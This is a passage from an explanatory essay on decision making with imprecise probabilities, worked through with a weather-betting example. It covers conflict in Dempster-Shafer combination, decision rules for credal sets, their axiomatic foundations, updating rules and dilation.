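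*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) points out that the equal split can even favour an act that is never better than its rival and sometimes worse. Suppose you know only that tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or wet. One act pays 10, 10 and 1 respectively, and another pays 10, 9 and 1. If you split the mass equally over the different payoffs each act can produce, the first act averages 5.5 (from 10 and 1), while the second averages about 6.7 (from 10, 9 and 1). Splitting over the weather avoids the mistake (7 against 6.7), but then you again need the right list of weather outcomes. The equal split is easiest to defend when the outcomes are symmetrical in a way that people can check, like the faces of a die.

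### When sources conflict

The forecast might also combine two sources. Suppose one gives dry and rain 0.5 each. The other puts 0.4 on dry and 0.6 on the group "dry or rain", because it has some evidence of dry weather and otherwise no idea. Smets's rule for independent sources multiplies their masses and gives each product to whatever the two groups have in common:

- dry: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5
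- rain: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3
- nothing: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

The remaining 0.2 comes from one source pointing to rain while the other points to dry. No outcome fits both, so this mass goes to the empty set. Dempster's rule, the older method, starts with the same products and then normalises them, which gives 0.625 for dry and 0.375 for rain.

Smets (2013), in *The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model*, objected that normalising hides the conflict between sources. In a weather version of an example he cited from Lotfi Zadeh, one forecaster gives dry 0.9 and snow 0.1, and another gives rain 0.9 and snow 0.1. They agree only on snow, which gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 when their forecasts are combined, and the other 0.99 goes to the empty set. Normalising divides by 0.01, which makes snow certain although both forecasters thought it unlikely. Smets recalled that he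 gave up normalisation in 1980, during a discussion with Zadeh and Ronald Yager.

He also had a formal argument, again about order. If a random device picks one of two states of belief, you should get the same result whether you update before or after averaging them. That holds only if the conflicting mass stays where it is. His second argument relied on his definition of plausibility, and he admitted that people could question it for that reason.

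*Reasoning with Mass Distributions* (2013) takes the opposite view. Mass on the empty set shows that some earlier observation was wrong, and keeping it there would weaken belief in the observations that are consistent with each other. This makes sense in the two-source example if the second source has a 0.4 chance of holding proof of dry weather and a 0.6 chance of knowing nothing. Rain is then impossible when the second source holds proof, and ruling out that case by Bayes' rule gives exactly 0.625 for dry.

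Zadeh's result looks less strange on the same assumption. One forecaster gave rain a probability of 0 and the other gave dry a probability of 0, so if both are completely reliable, only snow is left. But complete reliability is implausible, and Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, accordingly limits Dempster's rule to independent, reliable sources that have a complete list of outcomes and don't conflict much.

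For less reliable sources, Martin describes *discounting*, which multiplies a source's masses by its reliability and puts the remainder on the full list of outcomes. A small doubt about the sources removes the near-absurd result in Zadeh's example. If both forecasters have a reliability of 0.9, Dempster's rule gives snow only about 0.13 and dry and rain about 0.41 each, with 0.05 left open among the three.

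Discounting can also change the choice between A and B. If the second source has a reliability of 0.5, its mass on dry drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The combined masses are then 0.5 for dry, 0.4 for rain and 0.1 for conflict. After normalising, dry has a probability of about 0.56 and A has an expected value of about 6.44, so B is the better choice. A is better only if the reliability is above roughly 0.56. Anyone who normalises away the original 0.2 has therefore already made an assumption about how far to trust the second source.

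Smets thought that a large mass on the empty set should make people reconsider their evidence, and that reducing the conflict requires information from outside the model. But a large mass doesn't always mean that the sources disagree. Martin notes that combining a source with an exact copy of itself generally puts some mass on the empty set. If two sources each assign 0.5 to dry and 0.5 to rain, they agree completely, yet half their combined mass goes to the empty set.

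Smets's own method also normalises conflict, because the pignistic transformation divides by the mass outside the empty set. A is therefore worth 7.0 if the 0.2 stands for conflict and 6.8 if it stands for ignorance. Martin complains that this hides the conflict when the decision is made. The division also makes the order of averaging and converting matter again, which the equal split was supposed to prevent. Smets's method does let the decision maker see the conflict before betting, and go back and check the sources.

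### Predictions that break off

Suppose the forecaster runs ten weather models. Five predict dry weather, three predict rain and two crash, so 0.2 of the probability is missing. Normalising counts only the eight models that finished, which is right if the crashes have nothing to do with the weather. But if the models tend to crash while simulating storms, a crash is evidence of rain. In the extreme case, all of the missing 0.2 belongs to rain, A is worth 6.0 and B is better.

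We can settle this by checking old forecasts to see what the weather did after each crash. If it was dry after more than about 31 per cent of crashes, A is the better choice. With fewer records, we may only be able to give an interval for that frequency, which returns us to the case of ignorance.

In Solomonoff's mixture of programs, the predicted probabilities can also sum to less than one, because some programs produce no next symbol. Wyeth and Hutter explain that the usual fix is to ignore these programs and rescale the other predictions at each step. They don't think there is a canonical way to redistribute the lost probability, and there is no record of past crashes to guide the choice.

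### An outcome that nobody listed

The forecaster may also have kept 0.2 back for weather that isn't on the list. Smets allowed for this as a second source of mass on the empty set, because people can list only the possibilities they can conceive of, and some belief might have gone to ones they missed. *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (2023) draws on Smets's model for the same purpose, to represent what it calls radical uncertainty.

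Philosophers call the proposition that some unlisted possibility is true a *catch-all*, a term from Abner Shimony's 1970 work. In *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, de Canson (2020) describes a debate about what happens to the catch-all when people become aware of a new possibility. Someone expecting a book as a present might think of a novel or a collection of poems, and only later of short stories. On the refinement view, short stories were already part of the catch-all, so they take some of its probability. On the expansion view, they are an addition to the list. If our forecaster thinks of snow, then under refinement snow gets part of the 0.2, while dry and rain keep their 0.5 and 0.3.

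The main objection to the catch-all is that nobody knows what probability to give it. John Earman called giving it any probability "arational". Steele and Stefánsson argue that you can't tell whether your evidence favours a proposition when you don't know its content. Richard Bradley, who prefers the expansion view, raises much the same problem.

De Canson replies that people need a catch-all for unlisted possibilities whether or not they ever think of anything new. She argues that nobody should be completely certain about matters that only observation can settle, and that a person without a catch-all is certain their list is complete. She also denies that a probability for the catch-all is harder to justify than probabilities for other claims about the unobserved. This helps only a little, because in another chapter of her thesis she defends the view that no coherent degree of belief about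 the unobserved is better justified than any other.

A forecaster with good records can do a bit better than this. If one day in five has brought weather outside the two categories, 0.2 is a reasonable figure for tomorrow, even if the forecaster can't say what that other weather would be. The figure depends on tomorrow resembling the past, but so do the figures for dry and rain.

Even a well-supported 0.2 doesn't settle the choice between A and B. The worst-case value of 6.0 for A assumed that its lowest payoff was 2, but A might pay less, or nothing, in weather the forecaster hasn't thought of. B's payoff of 6.5 was given only for the two listed cases, so you would have to read the contracts to see what each pays in other weather. If both pay 0 there, A is better, by 5.6 to 5.2. If B pays 6.5 in all weather, A is better only if it would pay more than 4.5 on average in the unlisted cases.

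## Which option should one choose when the probabilities form a set?

If missing mass represents ignorance about how to divide probability among the listed outcomes, you have a credal set, and most options have a range of expected values. When the ranges overlap, maximising expected value doesn't settle the choice. Decision theorists have proposed several replacement rules, which give different answers even to a very small problem.

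Suppose the probability of dry weather, $p$, lies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and you can choose one of five contracts. As before, payoffs are in utility. A contract labelled (10, 0) yields 10 if it is dry and 0 if it rains.

| Contract | Expected value | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10$p$ | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| (0, 10) | 10(1 − $p$) | 3 | 7 | 4 |
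| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| (9, 0) | 9$p$ | 2.7 | 6.3 | 4.3 |

### Rules that score each option

The *maximin rule* is to choose the option with the highest lower expectation, which here is (4, 4). If you knew nothing about the weather, each contract's lower expectation would be its lowest payoff, so you would choose the contract whose lowest payoff is highest.

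The opposite rule, *maximax*, is to choose the option with the highest upper expectation. It leaves (10, 0) and (0, 10) tied at 7.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule (1951) is a compromise. You pick a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for optimism and score each option by

$$H_w(f)=(1-w)\,\underline{E}(f)+w\,\overline{E}(f).$$

The contract (10, 0) scores 3 + 4$w$, so it scores higher than (4, 4) when $w$ is above 0.25. The credal set does not determine which weight to use.

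*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one you could have had. For each distribution in the set, your regret is the shortfall from the highest expected value on offer, and you choose the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$R(f)=\max_{p\in C}\Bigl[\max_{g}E_p(g)-E_p(f)\Bigr].$$

If $p$ is 0.3, the best contract is (0, 10), worth 7, so (4, 4) falls short by 3 and (10, 0) by 4. If $p$ is 0.7, (10, 0) and (0, 10) swap roles. (4, 4) therefore has the smallest maximum regret, 3. Leonard Savage's original version compares payoffs in each state instead of expected values, and also favours (4, 4) here.

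Regret depends on the whole menu, so withdrawing a contract you had already rejected can change your choice. Suppose (0, 10) is withdrawn. At $p$ = 0.3 the best available value drops to 4, so the largest regret for (10, 0) is now 1. The largest regret for (4, 4) is still 3, at $p$ = 0.7, so you would switch from (4, 4) to (10, 0). Maximin doesn't have this problem, since an option's lower expectation doesn't depend on what else is on offer.

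### Rules that discard options

The other three rules don't try to find a single winner. They remove options that are clearly worse and leave you with the rest.

Under *interval dominance*, you discard $f$ if the lower expectation of some other option $g$ exceeds the upper expectation of $f$. The highest lower expectation is 4, and only (3.5, 3.5) is discarded, because its upper expectation is below that. The contract (9, 0) stays because its upper expectation is 6.3.

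But (9, 0) is never a sensible choice when (10, 0) is available. Interval dominance does not rule out (9, 0) because it compares the best case for (9, 0), at $p$ = 0.7, with the worst case for (10, 0), at $p$ = 0.3, even though $p$ can't have both values at once.

*Maximality* avoids the mistake by comparing options under the same distribution. You discard $f$ if some $g$ has a higher expected value for every distribution in the set, or in symbols if

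$$\underline{E}(g-f)>0.$$

The contract (10, 0) rules out (9, 0) because its expected payoff is higher by $p$, which is at least 0.3. Similarly, (4, 4) rules out (3.5, 3.5) because it pays more in both states. The other three contracts are *maximal*, since the ranking of any two of them reverses at some $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* first removes every option that another one matches or beats in all states. This step would remove (9, 0) before any rule is applied, but interval dominance is still too lenient afterwards. A contract that pays 9 if it is dry and 0.2 if it rains survives the first step, because (10, 0) pays less in rain. It also passes interval dominance, with an upper expectation of 6.36. Yet (10, 0) has a higher expected value for every $p$ from 0.3 to 0.7, so the new contract isn't maximal.

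Under *E-admissibility*, the strictest of the three rules, you keep an option only if it has the highest expected value for at least one distribution in the credal set. The contract (10, 0) is best when $p$ is 0.5 or more, and (0, 10) is best when $p$ is 0.5 or less. One of them is always worth at least 5, so (4, 4) is never best and isn't E-admissible.

| Rule | Contracts it leaves |
|---|---|
| maximin | (4, 4) |
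| maximax | (10, 0), (0, 10) |
| Hurwicz, $w$ below 0.25 | (4, 4) |
| Hurwicz, $w$ above 0.25 | (10, 0), (0, 10) |
| minimax regret | (4, 4) |
| interval dominance | all except (3.5, 3.5) |
| maximality | (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) |
| E-admissibility | (10, 0), (0, 10) |

In general, once you have removed options that others beat outright, every maximax choice is E-admissible, every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option passes interval dominance. A maximin choice is also always maximal, but the example shows that it need not be E-admissible.

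The three discarding rules also respond sensibly to information, since shrinking the credal set may rule out more options but never brings one back. Under maximin, however, learning that $p$ is between 0.45 and 0.55 raises the lower expectations of (10, 0) and (0, 10) to 4.5, so you drop (4, 4) for contracts you had previously ruled out.

Interval dominance does take less computation than maximality when there are many options. With $n$ options, it requires $2n$ calculations of a lower or upper expectation, while maximality requires $n^2-n$, one for each ordered pair. For 100 options, that is 200 calculations instead of 9,900. Since interval dominance never removes a maximal option, you can use it as a quick first filter.

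### Tossing a coin between two options

Suppose you toss a fair coin and take (10, 0) on heads and (0, 10) on tails. Whether it is dry or rains, you have an even chance of 10 or 0. The toss therefore has an expected value of 5 whatever $p$ is, so it beats (4, 4) for every distribution in the set.

When the toss is added to the menu, the rules that favoured (4, 4) no longer select it. The toss has a lower expectation of 5, compared with 4 for (4, 4), and a largest regret of 2, compared with 3. (4, 4) is also no longer maximal. No other mix of the contracts can guarantee more than 5, because no contract is worth more than 5 at $p$ = 0.5.

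More generally, maximality and E-admissibility select the same options if you may randomise freely. So an option like (4, 4), which is maximal but best for no distribution, always loses to some randomised choice. That seems a good argument for E-admissibility, at least where randomising is possible and carries no penalty. The two rules also agree whenever there are only two options.

The payoffs are in utility, so they should already reflect any dislike of risk, and the chance of ending up with 0 is not a further reason to reject the toss. A stronger objection is that once the coin lands, you hold either (10, 0) or (0, 10), each with a lower expectation of 3, and a maximin chooser would want to swap it for (4, 4). Whether you should stick to the plan and keep what you hold is a question about choices over time.

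### When the averages in the set matter

The averages that a convex credal set has to contain make no difference to maximin or maximality, but they can matter for E-admissibility.

Suppose a sixth contract pays 5.5 in either weather. At $p$ = 0.5 the two bets are worth 5 each, so the new contract is best and hence E-admissible. Now suppose you have two expert forecasts, $p$ = 0.3 and $p$ = 0.7, and no reason to believe anything in between. Under either forecast one of the bets is worth 7, so the new contract is no longer E-admissible. It was E-admissible before only because the set included distributions that neither expert believes.

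Troffaes (2007), in *Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice*, attributes the difference between maximality and E-admissibility to pairwise comparison. You can test whether an option is maximal by comparing it with one rival at a time, and you can use a different distribution for each rival. E-admissibility requires a single distribution under which the option beats or ties with all its rivals. He notes that if there are finitely many states, then for any two different sets of distributions there is some decision problem in which they give different E-admissible options.

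The extra sensitivity makes E-admissibility harder to approximate. If you replace the credal set with a finite grid of distributions, Troffaes's upper bound on the grid's size is about six billion distributions for eight outcomes and a total error of at most 0.1 in the probabilities. For maximality, you need to approximate only the corners of the set, which are 0.3 and 0.7 in the weather example. When the problem is small and the credal set has a simple description, you can avoid the grid by using one linear program per option to check E-admissibility exactly.

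### The axioms behind the rules

One way to judge a rule is by the preferences it requires. The standard axioms for expected utility include *completeness* (you can compare any two acts) and *independence* (mixing both acts with the same third act doesn't change which you prefer). To mix two acts, you choose between them using a randomising device with known odds, such as a fair coin.

Maximin conflicts with independence. A maximin chooser prefers (4, 4) to (10, 0) because their lower expectations are 4 and 3. If each is mixed half and half with (0, 10), the first mixture is worth 2 if it is dry and 7 if it rains, with a lower expectation of 3.5, and the second is worth 5 in either weather. The preference reverses because (0, 10) hedges (10, 0), yielding 10 exactly when (10, 0) yields 0.

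Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, weaken independence to allow for hedging. Their *certainty-independence* applies only when the act mixed into both options has the same result in every state, and such an act can't hedge anything. For example, mixing (4, 4) and (10, 0) half and half with a sure 2 changes their lower expectations from 4 and 3 to 3 and 2.5, which keeps their order. Gilboa and Schmeidler argue that people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily than one with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences.

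They then add *uncertainty aversion*: if you find two acts equally good, you find a mixture of them at least as good as either. With the remaining standard axioms, including completeness, this is equivalent to ranking acts by

$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}E_p\bigl(u(f)\bigr)$$

for some utility function $u$ and some closed convex set $C$ of distributions. The set is unique unless you are indifferent between everything.

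The proof values each act at the sure payoff that you find equally good. The axioms ensure that these values satisfy the conditions for a coherent lower prevision. For every act, there is then a distribution under which its expected value equals its assigned value and every other act has an expected value at least as high as its own assigned value. The set $C$ collects these distributions. In the weather example, valuing (10, 0) at 3 gives $p$ = 0.3, and valuing (0, 10) at 3 gives $p$ = 0.7.

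David Schmeidler's *Choquet expected utility*, published in 1989, weakens independence differently. It ranks acts by the Choquet integral of their utility, and it requires independence only when no two of the three acts move in opposite directions from one state to another. For instance, mixing (4, 4) and (10, 0) with (9, 0) must preserve their ranking, but mixing them with (0, 10) need not. A constant act never moves in the opposite direction to another act, so this condition implies certainty-independence. It doesn't imply uncertainty aversion, so the model also allows for people who like ambiguity. If you add uncertainty aversion, the capacity is 2-monotone and the Choquet integral is again a minimum over the core.

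Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, keeps independence and gives up completeness. You prefer one act to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every distribution in your set, the same comparison that maximality uses. If neither act meets this condition, you have no preference between them.

| Model | Standard axiom it weakens | What it has instead |
|---|---|---|
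| maximin | independence | independence for mixtures with constants, plus uncertainty aversion |
| Choquet expected utility | independence | independence for acts that never move in opposite directions |
| Bewley's model | completeness | some pairs of acts have no ranking, plus inertia |

### Living with incomplete preferences

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If you were indifferent between (4, 4) and (10, 0), you would prefer (4.1, 4.1) to (10, 0). On Bewley's account you still couldn't rank these two options, because (10, 0) is worth more than 4.1 for much of the range of probabilities. You would prefer a sure payoff to (10, 0) only if it were above 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this insensitivity to small improvements to answer the behaviourist objection that nobody could tell the two attitudes apart by watching someone choose.

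People who choose arbitrarily between unranked options can lose out. Suppose you swap (4, 4) for (10, 0), and then swap (10, 0) for (3.5, 3.5). In each swap, the new option is neither better nor worse than the old one, because the expected value of (10, 0) is 10$p$, which may be as low as 3 or as high as 7. But after both swaps you have lost 0.5 for certain.

Bewley's answer is to assume *inertia*, meaning that you leave the status quo only for something you prefer. Someone holding (4, 4) would refuse (10, 0), so the first swap never happens. They would accept the coin toss, which is better for every $p$. Inertia also answers the philosopher Jon Williamson's objection that imprecise beliefs lead to paralysis, because you carry on with what you were doing.

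Inertia also explains some ordinary behaviour. Under the standard theory, two people whose probabilities for dry weather are 0.50 and 0.52 should be willing to bet with each other at 0.51, but people often disagree and rarely bet. In Bewley's model, two people bet only if one person's lowest probability is above the other's highest.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's model doesn't always have this effect. Suppose someone holds (10, 0) and can add a small bet that loses 1 if it is dry and wins 1 if it rains. Under maximin he accepts, because the bet raises the lower expectation of the total from 3 to 3.4. He would refuse the reverse bet, which lowers it to 2.6. An expected-utility maximiser with $p$ = 0.3 would make the same choices. On Bewley's account he refuses both bets, because each has a negative expected value for some $p$ in the range.

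The drawback is that your choice depends on where you start. One person keeps (4, 4) and another keeps (10, 0), though they have the same beliefs and tastes. It also isn't always clear what the status quo is, and Bewley offers three versions of the inertia assumption. In the first, an option is new if you had previously given its arrival a probability of zero, and the status quo is whatever you had planned before it came up. He claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not that rationality requires it.

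### Two softer models

Maximin treats every distribution inside the set as fully relevant and every distribution outside it as irrelevant. The *variational* model, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, replaces that sharp boundary with a cost:

$$V(f)=\min_{p}\bigl[E_p(u(f))+c(p)\bigr].$$

The penalty $c(p)$ is never negative and is zero for at least one distribution. A less plausible distribution has a higher penalty, so it affects the minimum only if the act's expected utility under it is very low. Maximin is the special case where the penalty is zero inside the credal set and infinite outside it.

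Suppose the penalty is 50($p$ − 0.5)². For (10, 0), the minimum of expected payoff plus penalty is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, at $p$ = 0.4, so you prefer it to (4, 4). But if you multiply all the payoffs by ten, the minimum for (100, 0) is 12.5, at $p$ = 0, so you prefer (40, 40). Larger stakes make you more cautious, which certainty-independence doesn't allow.

The *smooth* model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) has no minimum. It puts a probability $\mu$ on each distribution and averages the expected utilities after bending them with a function $\varphi$:

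$$V(f)=\sum_{p}\mu(p)\,\varphi\bigl(E_p(u(f))\bigr).$$

A straight-line $\varphi$ gives ordinary expected utility, while a concave one gives ambiguity aversion. Suppose you put half the weight on $p$ = 0.3 and half on $p$ = 0.7, so that (10, 0) is worth 3 or 7. If $\varphi$ is the square root, (10, 0) is as good as a sure 4.79, so you prefer it to (4, 4). With the more sharply curved $\varphi(x)=-1/x^2$, (10, 0) is only as good as a sure 3.90, so you prefer (4, 4).

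The smooth model separates how uncertain you are ($\mu$) from how much you mind the uncertainty ($\varphi$), which maximin doesn't. But it requires a precise probability over probabilities, which is a demanding assumption for anyone who moved to credal sets because the evidence couldn't support precise numbers.

### Is the pessimism justified?

The contract (4, 4) has a higher expected value than (10, 0) only if $p$ is below 0.4, and a higher expected value than (0, 10) only if $p$ is above 0.6, so no single value of $p$ makes it the best of the three. A maximin chooser acts as though the weather will be unfavourable for whichever contract he takes. He has no evidence for this, and complete uncertainty about $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7 gives him no more reason to expect the worst than the best.

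One reply is that if you accept Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, you must act as if you ranked options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities. But the pessimism comes from the uncertainty aversion axiom. If you reverse it, so that a mixture of two equally good acts is never better than either, the corresponding argument gives maximax. The axioms show what maximin commits you to, but a person who doesn't already dislike ambiguity has no reason to accept uncertainty aversion.

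The theorem shows that maximin can be less extreme than it sounds, because $C$ comes from the person's preferences and may be smaller than the range the evidence allows. For example, when there are two states, applying Hurwicz's rule to the interval from 0.3 to 0.7, with a weight $w$ of at most one half on the best case, leads to the same choices as applying maximin to the interval from 0.3 + 0.4$w$ to 0.7 − 0.4$w$. If someone's choices fit maximin on the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, you can't tell from those choices alone whether the person is completely pessimistic about that range or moderately pessimistic about a wider one.

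Another reply is that maximin gives a guarantee. As long as the true probability is in the set, (4, 4) has an expected value of 4, and no other contract on the original list has a minimum expected value that high. But you give up 1 in expected value if $p$ is 0.5 and 3 if it is 0.3 or 0.7. If you accept that loss because you need at least 4 to stay in business, then the utility of 0 was wrong and you should correct it. The guarantee also depends on the set being right, and it doesn't cover a $p$ of 0.1.

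The argument does have force in statistics, where a procedure has to work for users with different beliefs. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect their result with Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which he thought generally reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Even in statistics, the rule ranks the coin toss above (4, 4) if randomising is allowed.

The case for pessimism is strongest when you face a real opponent. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* describes maximin as a game in which nature picks a distribution from the set to minimise your expected gain. The weather doesn't do this, but a competitor or an attacker may, and in that case expecting the worst is a forecast of what they will do.

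If an opponent chooses $p$, the value of randomising depends on whether he sees the result of your coin toss first. If he must choose before the toss, randomising guarantees you an expected payoff of 5. If he can choose afterwards, he picks 0.3 when you hold (10, 0) and 0.7 when you hold (0, 10), so your expected payoff is only 3. (4, 4) is then the better choice, even though it is not the best option under any single distribution.

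### A betting test

Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, tested some of these ideas by simulating players who bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player saw four new tosses and a randomly drawn price between 0 and 1. The player could buy a ticket at that price that paid 1 on heads, take the opposite side of the bet, or stay out. Each test ran for 1,000 games, and the player remembered all earlier tosses. The coin's probability of heads in a test was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

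The precise player, Stan, started by treating all biases as equally likely, like the learner who saw the doubling runs, and so used the same $(h+1)/(n+2)$ rule. The main imprecise player started with a credal set whose two extreme members were set as if already updated on 100 tosses, with 99 heads in one case and 1 in the other. This player updated every member by Bayes' rule and chose using Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 3/4 on the upper expectation, because earlier studies of the same task had found it the best rule for imprecise players.

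Stan did as well as the imprecise player when the coin was only moderately biased and better when it was strongly biased. In an example from Peden and colleagues, the coin has landed heads in eight of nine tosses and a ticket that bets on heads costs 0.7. Stan's probability of heads is 0.82, so he buys the ticket. The imprecise player's interval runs from 0.08 to 0.98, which gives a score of 0.06 for buying the ticket and 0.39 for betting on tails, so he chooses tails. If the true chance of heads is 0.9, the imprecise player loses 0.2 on average.

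*Alpha cut*, a faster way of updating, discards members of the set that gave the evidence a much lower probability than the best member did. It made no significant difference to profits. A variant that relied on whichever side had come up more often caught up with Stan on strongly biased coins but did badly on the others. The only imprecise player to match Stan started with the interval from 0 to 1 and calculated his later intervals from the observed tosses, using a method from classical statistics.

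The dilemma described in the paper is that a set wide enough to represent real ignorance performs worse than a single distribution. But this result depends heavily on the ends of the set. When a player compares the two sides of a bet under Hurwicz's rule, the weight $w$ cancels out, and he favours heads whenever the price is below the midpoint of his interval. With a weight of 3/4, he also always bets. His midpoint after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+50)/(n+100)$, so he bets exactly like a Bayesian who started out nearly certain that the coin was close to fair. That is a poor starting point for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, whether or not the player's beliefs form a set.

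The same calculation suggests why optimism did well in this task. A maximin player does not bet whenever the price falls inside his interval, as it does in the example. Because prices were random, he passed up many bets that would have made money. Against someone who knew the coin's bias and set the prices, the optimist could lose every time, because he would always take the wrong side at a price between the true bias and his midpoint. A maximin player whose interval contained the true bias would refuse all of those bets.

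## How should a set of probabilities be updated, and does it make plans inconsistent?

Someone with a single probability distribution updates it by Bayes' rule. When they learn that an event has happened, they drop every outcome outside it and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With a credal set, which contains many distributions, the obvious method is to update each one this way. But this can make a precise belief vague whatever they observe, and it can lead them to abandon a plan even when nothing unexpected has happened.

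### Two ways to update

The *generalised Bayes rule* conditions every member of the set on what you have learned. If every member of $C$ gives the event $E$ a positive probability, the new set is

$$C_E=\{\,p(\cdot\mid E): p\in C\,\}.$$

In Ellsberg's urn, where red, black and yellow have probabilities 1/3, λ and 2/3 − λ, suppose someone draws a ball and tells you only that it isn't yellow. Each member of the set now gives red a probability of

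$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+\lambda}=\frac{1}{1+3\lambda},$$

which is 1 if there are no black balls and 1/3 if there are no yellow ones. Red therefore ranges from 1/3 to 1, and black from 0 to 2/3.

Walley's argument for the rule uses bets that are called off if $E$ doesn't happen. Suppose you pay $x$ for a ticket that pays 1 on red, and you get your money back if the ball is yellow. You gain 1 − $x$ on red and lose $x$ on black, so in the worst case, λ = 2/3, your expected gain is (1 − $x$)/3 − 2$x$/3. This is zero when $x$ is 1/3, the lower probability of red after updating. Under the rule, then, the most you would pay for a bet after learning $E$ is the most you would have paid beforehand for the same bet, called off if $E$ doesn't happen.

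The main alternative is *maximum-likelihood updating*, which Gilboa and Schmeidler studied in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993). You keep only the members of the set that gave the observation the highest probability, and condition those. "Not yellow" had probability 1/3 + λ, which is highest at λ = 2/3, so the updated probabilities are exactly 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black. Dempster's rule gives the same answer, because the mass of 2/3 on "black or yellow" moves to black once yellow is ruled out. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the two methods agree whenever the credal set is the core of a 2-monotone capacity.

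The result is suspiciously precise, because after one draw you become certain that an urn you knew almost nothing about contains no yellow balls. The method discards even a member with λ = 0.6, which gave "not yellow" a probability of 0.93.

The generalised Bayes rule can have the opposite fault, called *belief inertia*, in which new evidence fails to narrow the interval of probabilities. Anna Mahtani's survey chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of taking a coin from a bag of coins with unknown biases and tossing it 25 times. Some philosophers hold that your probabilities should cover every chance the evidence leaves open, so your probability for heads on the last toss starts out anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the first 24 tosses all land heads. A member of the set that started with all biases equally likely now gives heads a probability of 25/26, or about 0.96. But a member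 whose starting probabilities matched those you would have after seeing a million tails gives about 0.000025. However many heads you see, the set contains a member that started out favouring tails strongly enough to keep its probability for heads near 0, so the interval never shrinks.

Maximum-likelihood updating has the opposite problem with the same coin. If the bag might contain a two-headed coin, a single head eliminates every member of the set that doesn't give heads probability one on every toss. A later tail then has probability zero under every remaining member, so the set can't be updated on it. In practice people start with a smaller set or use a softer rule such as alpha cut, as Peden and colleagues did for their imprecise bettors. Someone still has to choose the size of the set or the strictness of the cut, because the evidence doesn't determine either.

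### Dilation

Let $X$ be a proposition about which you know nothing, so its probability $x$ could be anything from 0 to 1. In an example Mahtani takes from the philosopher Roger White, a friend who knows whether $X$ is true paints over both sides of a fair coin. On the heads side he writes whichever of "$X$" and "not $X$" is true, and on the tails side he writes the false one. He tosses the coin in front of you, and it lands with "$X$" facing up.

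You can now be sure that the coin landed heads if and only if $X$ is true. Before the toss, a member of your set that gave $X$ the probability $x$ assigned these probabilities:

| | $X$ is true | $X$ is false |
|---|---|---|
| heads | $x/2$ ("$X$" faces up) | $(1-x)/2$ ("not $X$" faces up) |
| tails | $x/2$ ("not $X$" faces up) | $(1-x)/2$ ("$X$" faces up) |

"$X$" faces up in two of the four cases, with a total probability of $x/2+(1-x)/2=1/2$. The probability of heads, given that "$X$" faces up, is therefore

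$$\frac{x/2}{1/2}=x.$$

Since $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, your probability for heads has widened from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval. If "not $X$" had faced up, the probability of heads would have been 1 − $x$, which covers the same interval. When an interval widens whichever way an observation turns out, this is called *dilation*.

White thinks this counts against imprecise probabilities. You know the coin is fair, and seeing a painted word you know nothing about doesn't seem to give you evidence about how it landed. You also knew in advance that you would end up with the whole interval, so if that is the right attitude after the toss, it is hard to see why it wasn't right before. The alternative is to keep heads at 0.5 and move $X$ to 0.5 as well, since they are now either both true or both false. But then you would be learning something about $X$ from the toss of a fair coin, and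 you would learn the same thing whichever side came up.

Defenders reply that the painted word often is evidence about the coin. Suppose $X$ says that you have just won the lottery. Your friend has almost certainly written "not $X$" on the heads side, so if you see "$X$" you should be nearly certain that the coin landed tails. The more probable $X$ is, the more seeing "$X$" favours heads over tails. If you have no idea how probable $X$ is, you have evidence about the coin but don't know which side it favours.

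This account of the mathematics seems right to me, and it also greatly weakens the point about knowing in advance.

For each member, the expected value of the updated probability for heads is the equally weighted average of $x$ and 1 − $x$, which is 0.5, the same as before the toss. The two wide intervals don't show this, because a member near the top of one is near the bottom of the other. Richard Bradley adds that the vagueness existed before the toss, since your probability for heads *given* that "$X$" faces up already covered the whole interval. The interval for heads widens only as far as your interval for $X$. If you had put the probability of $X$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the interval for heads would have widened to the same range.

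### When free information is unwelcome

Dilation causes trouble when you have to act on the widened belief. Suppose you can choose between a bet that pays 10 if the coin landed heads and 0 otherwise, and a sure 4. If you choose without looking at the coin, the bet has an expected value of 5 under every probability in the set, so you take it. If you look first, the lower expectation of the bet drops to 0 whichever word faces up, and under the maximin rule (choose the highest lower expectation) you take the sure 4. A maximin chooser who foresees this would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid looking.

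An expected-utility maximiser would never do this. I. J. Good proved that free evidence can't lower the expected value of your decision, because you can always ignore it and choose what you would have chosen anyway. For a single distribution $p$, acts $a$ and possible observations $e$,

$$\sum_e p(e)\max_a E_p(a\mid e)\ \ge\ \max_a E_p(a).$$

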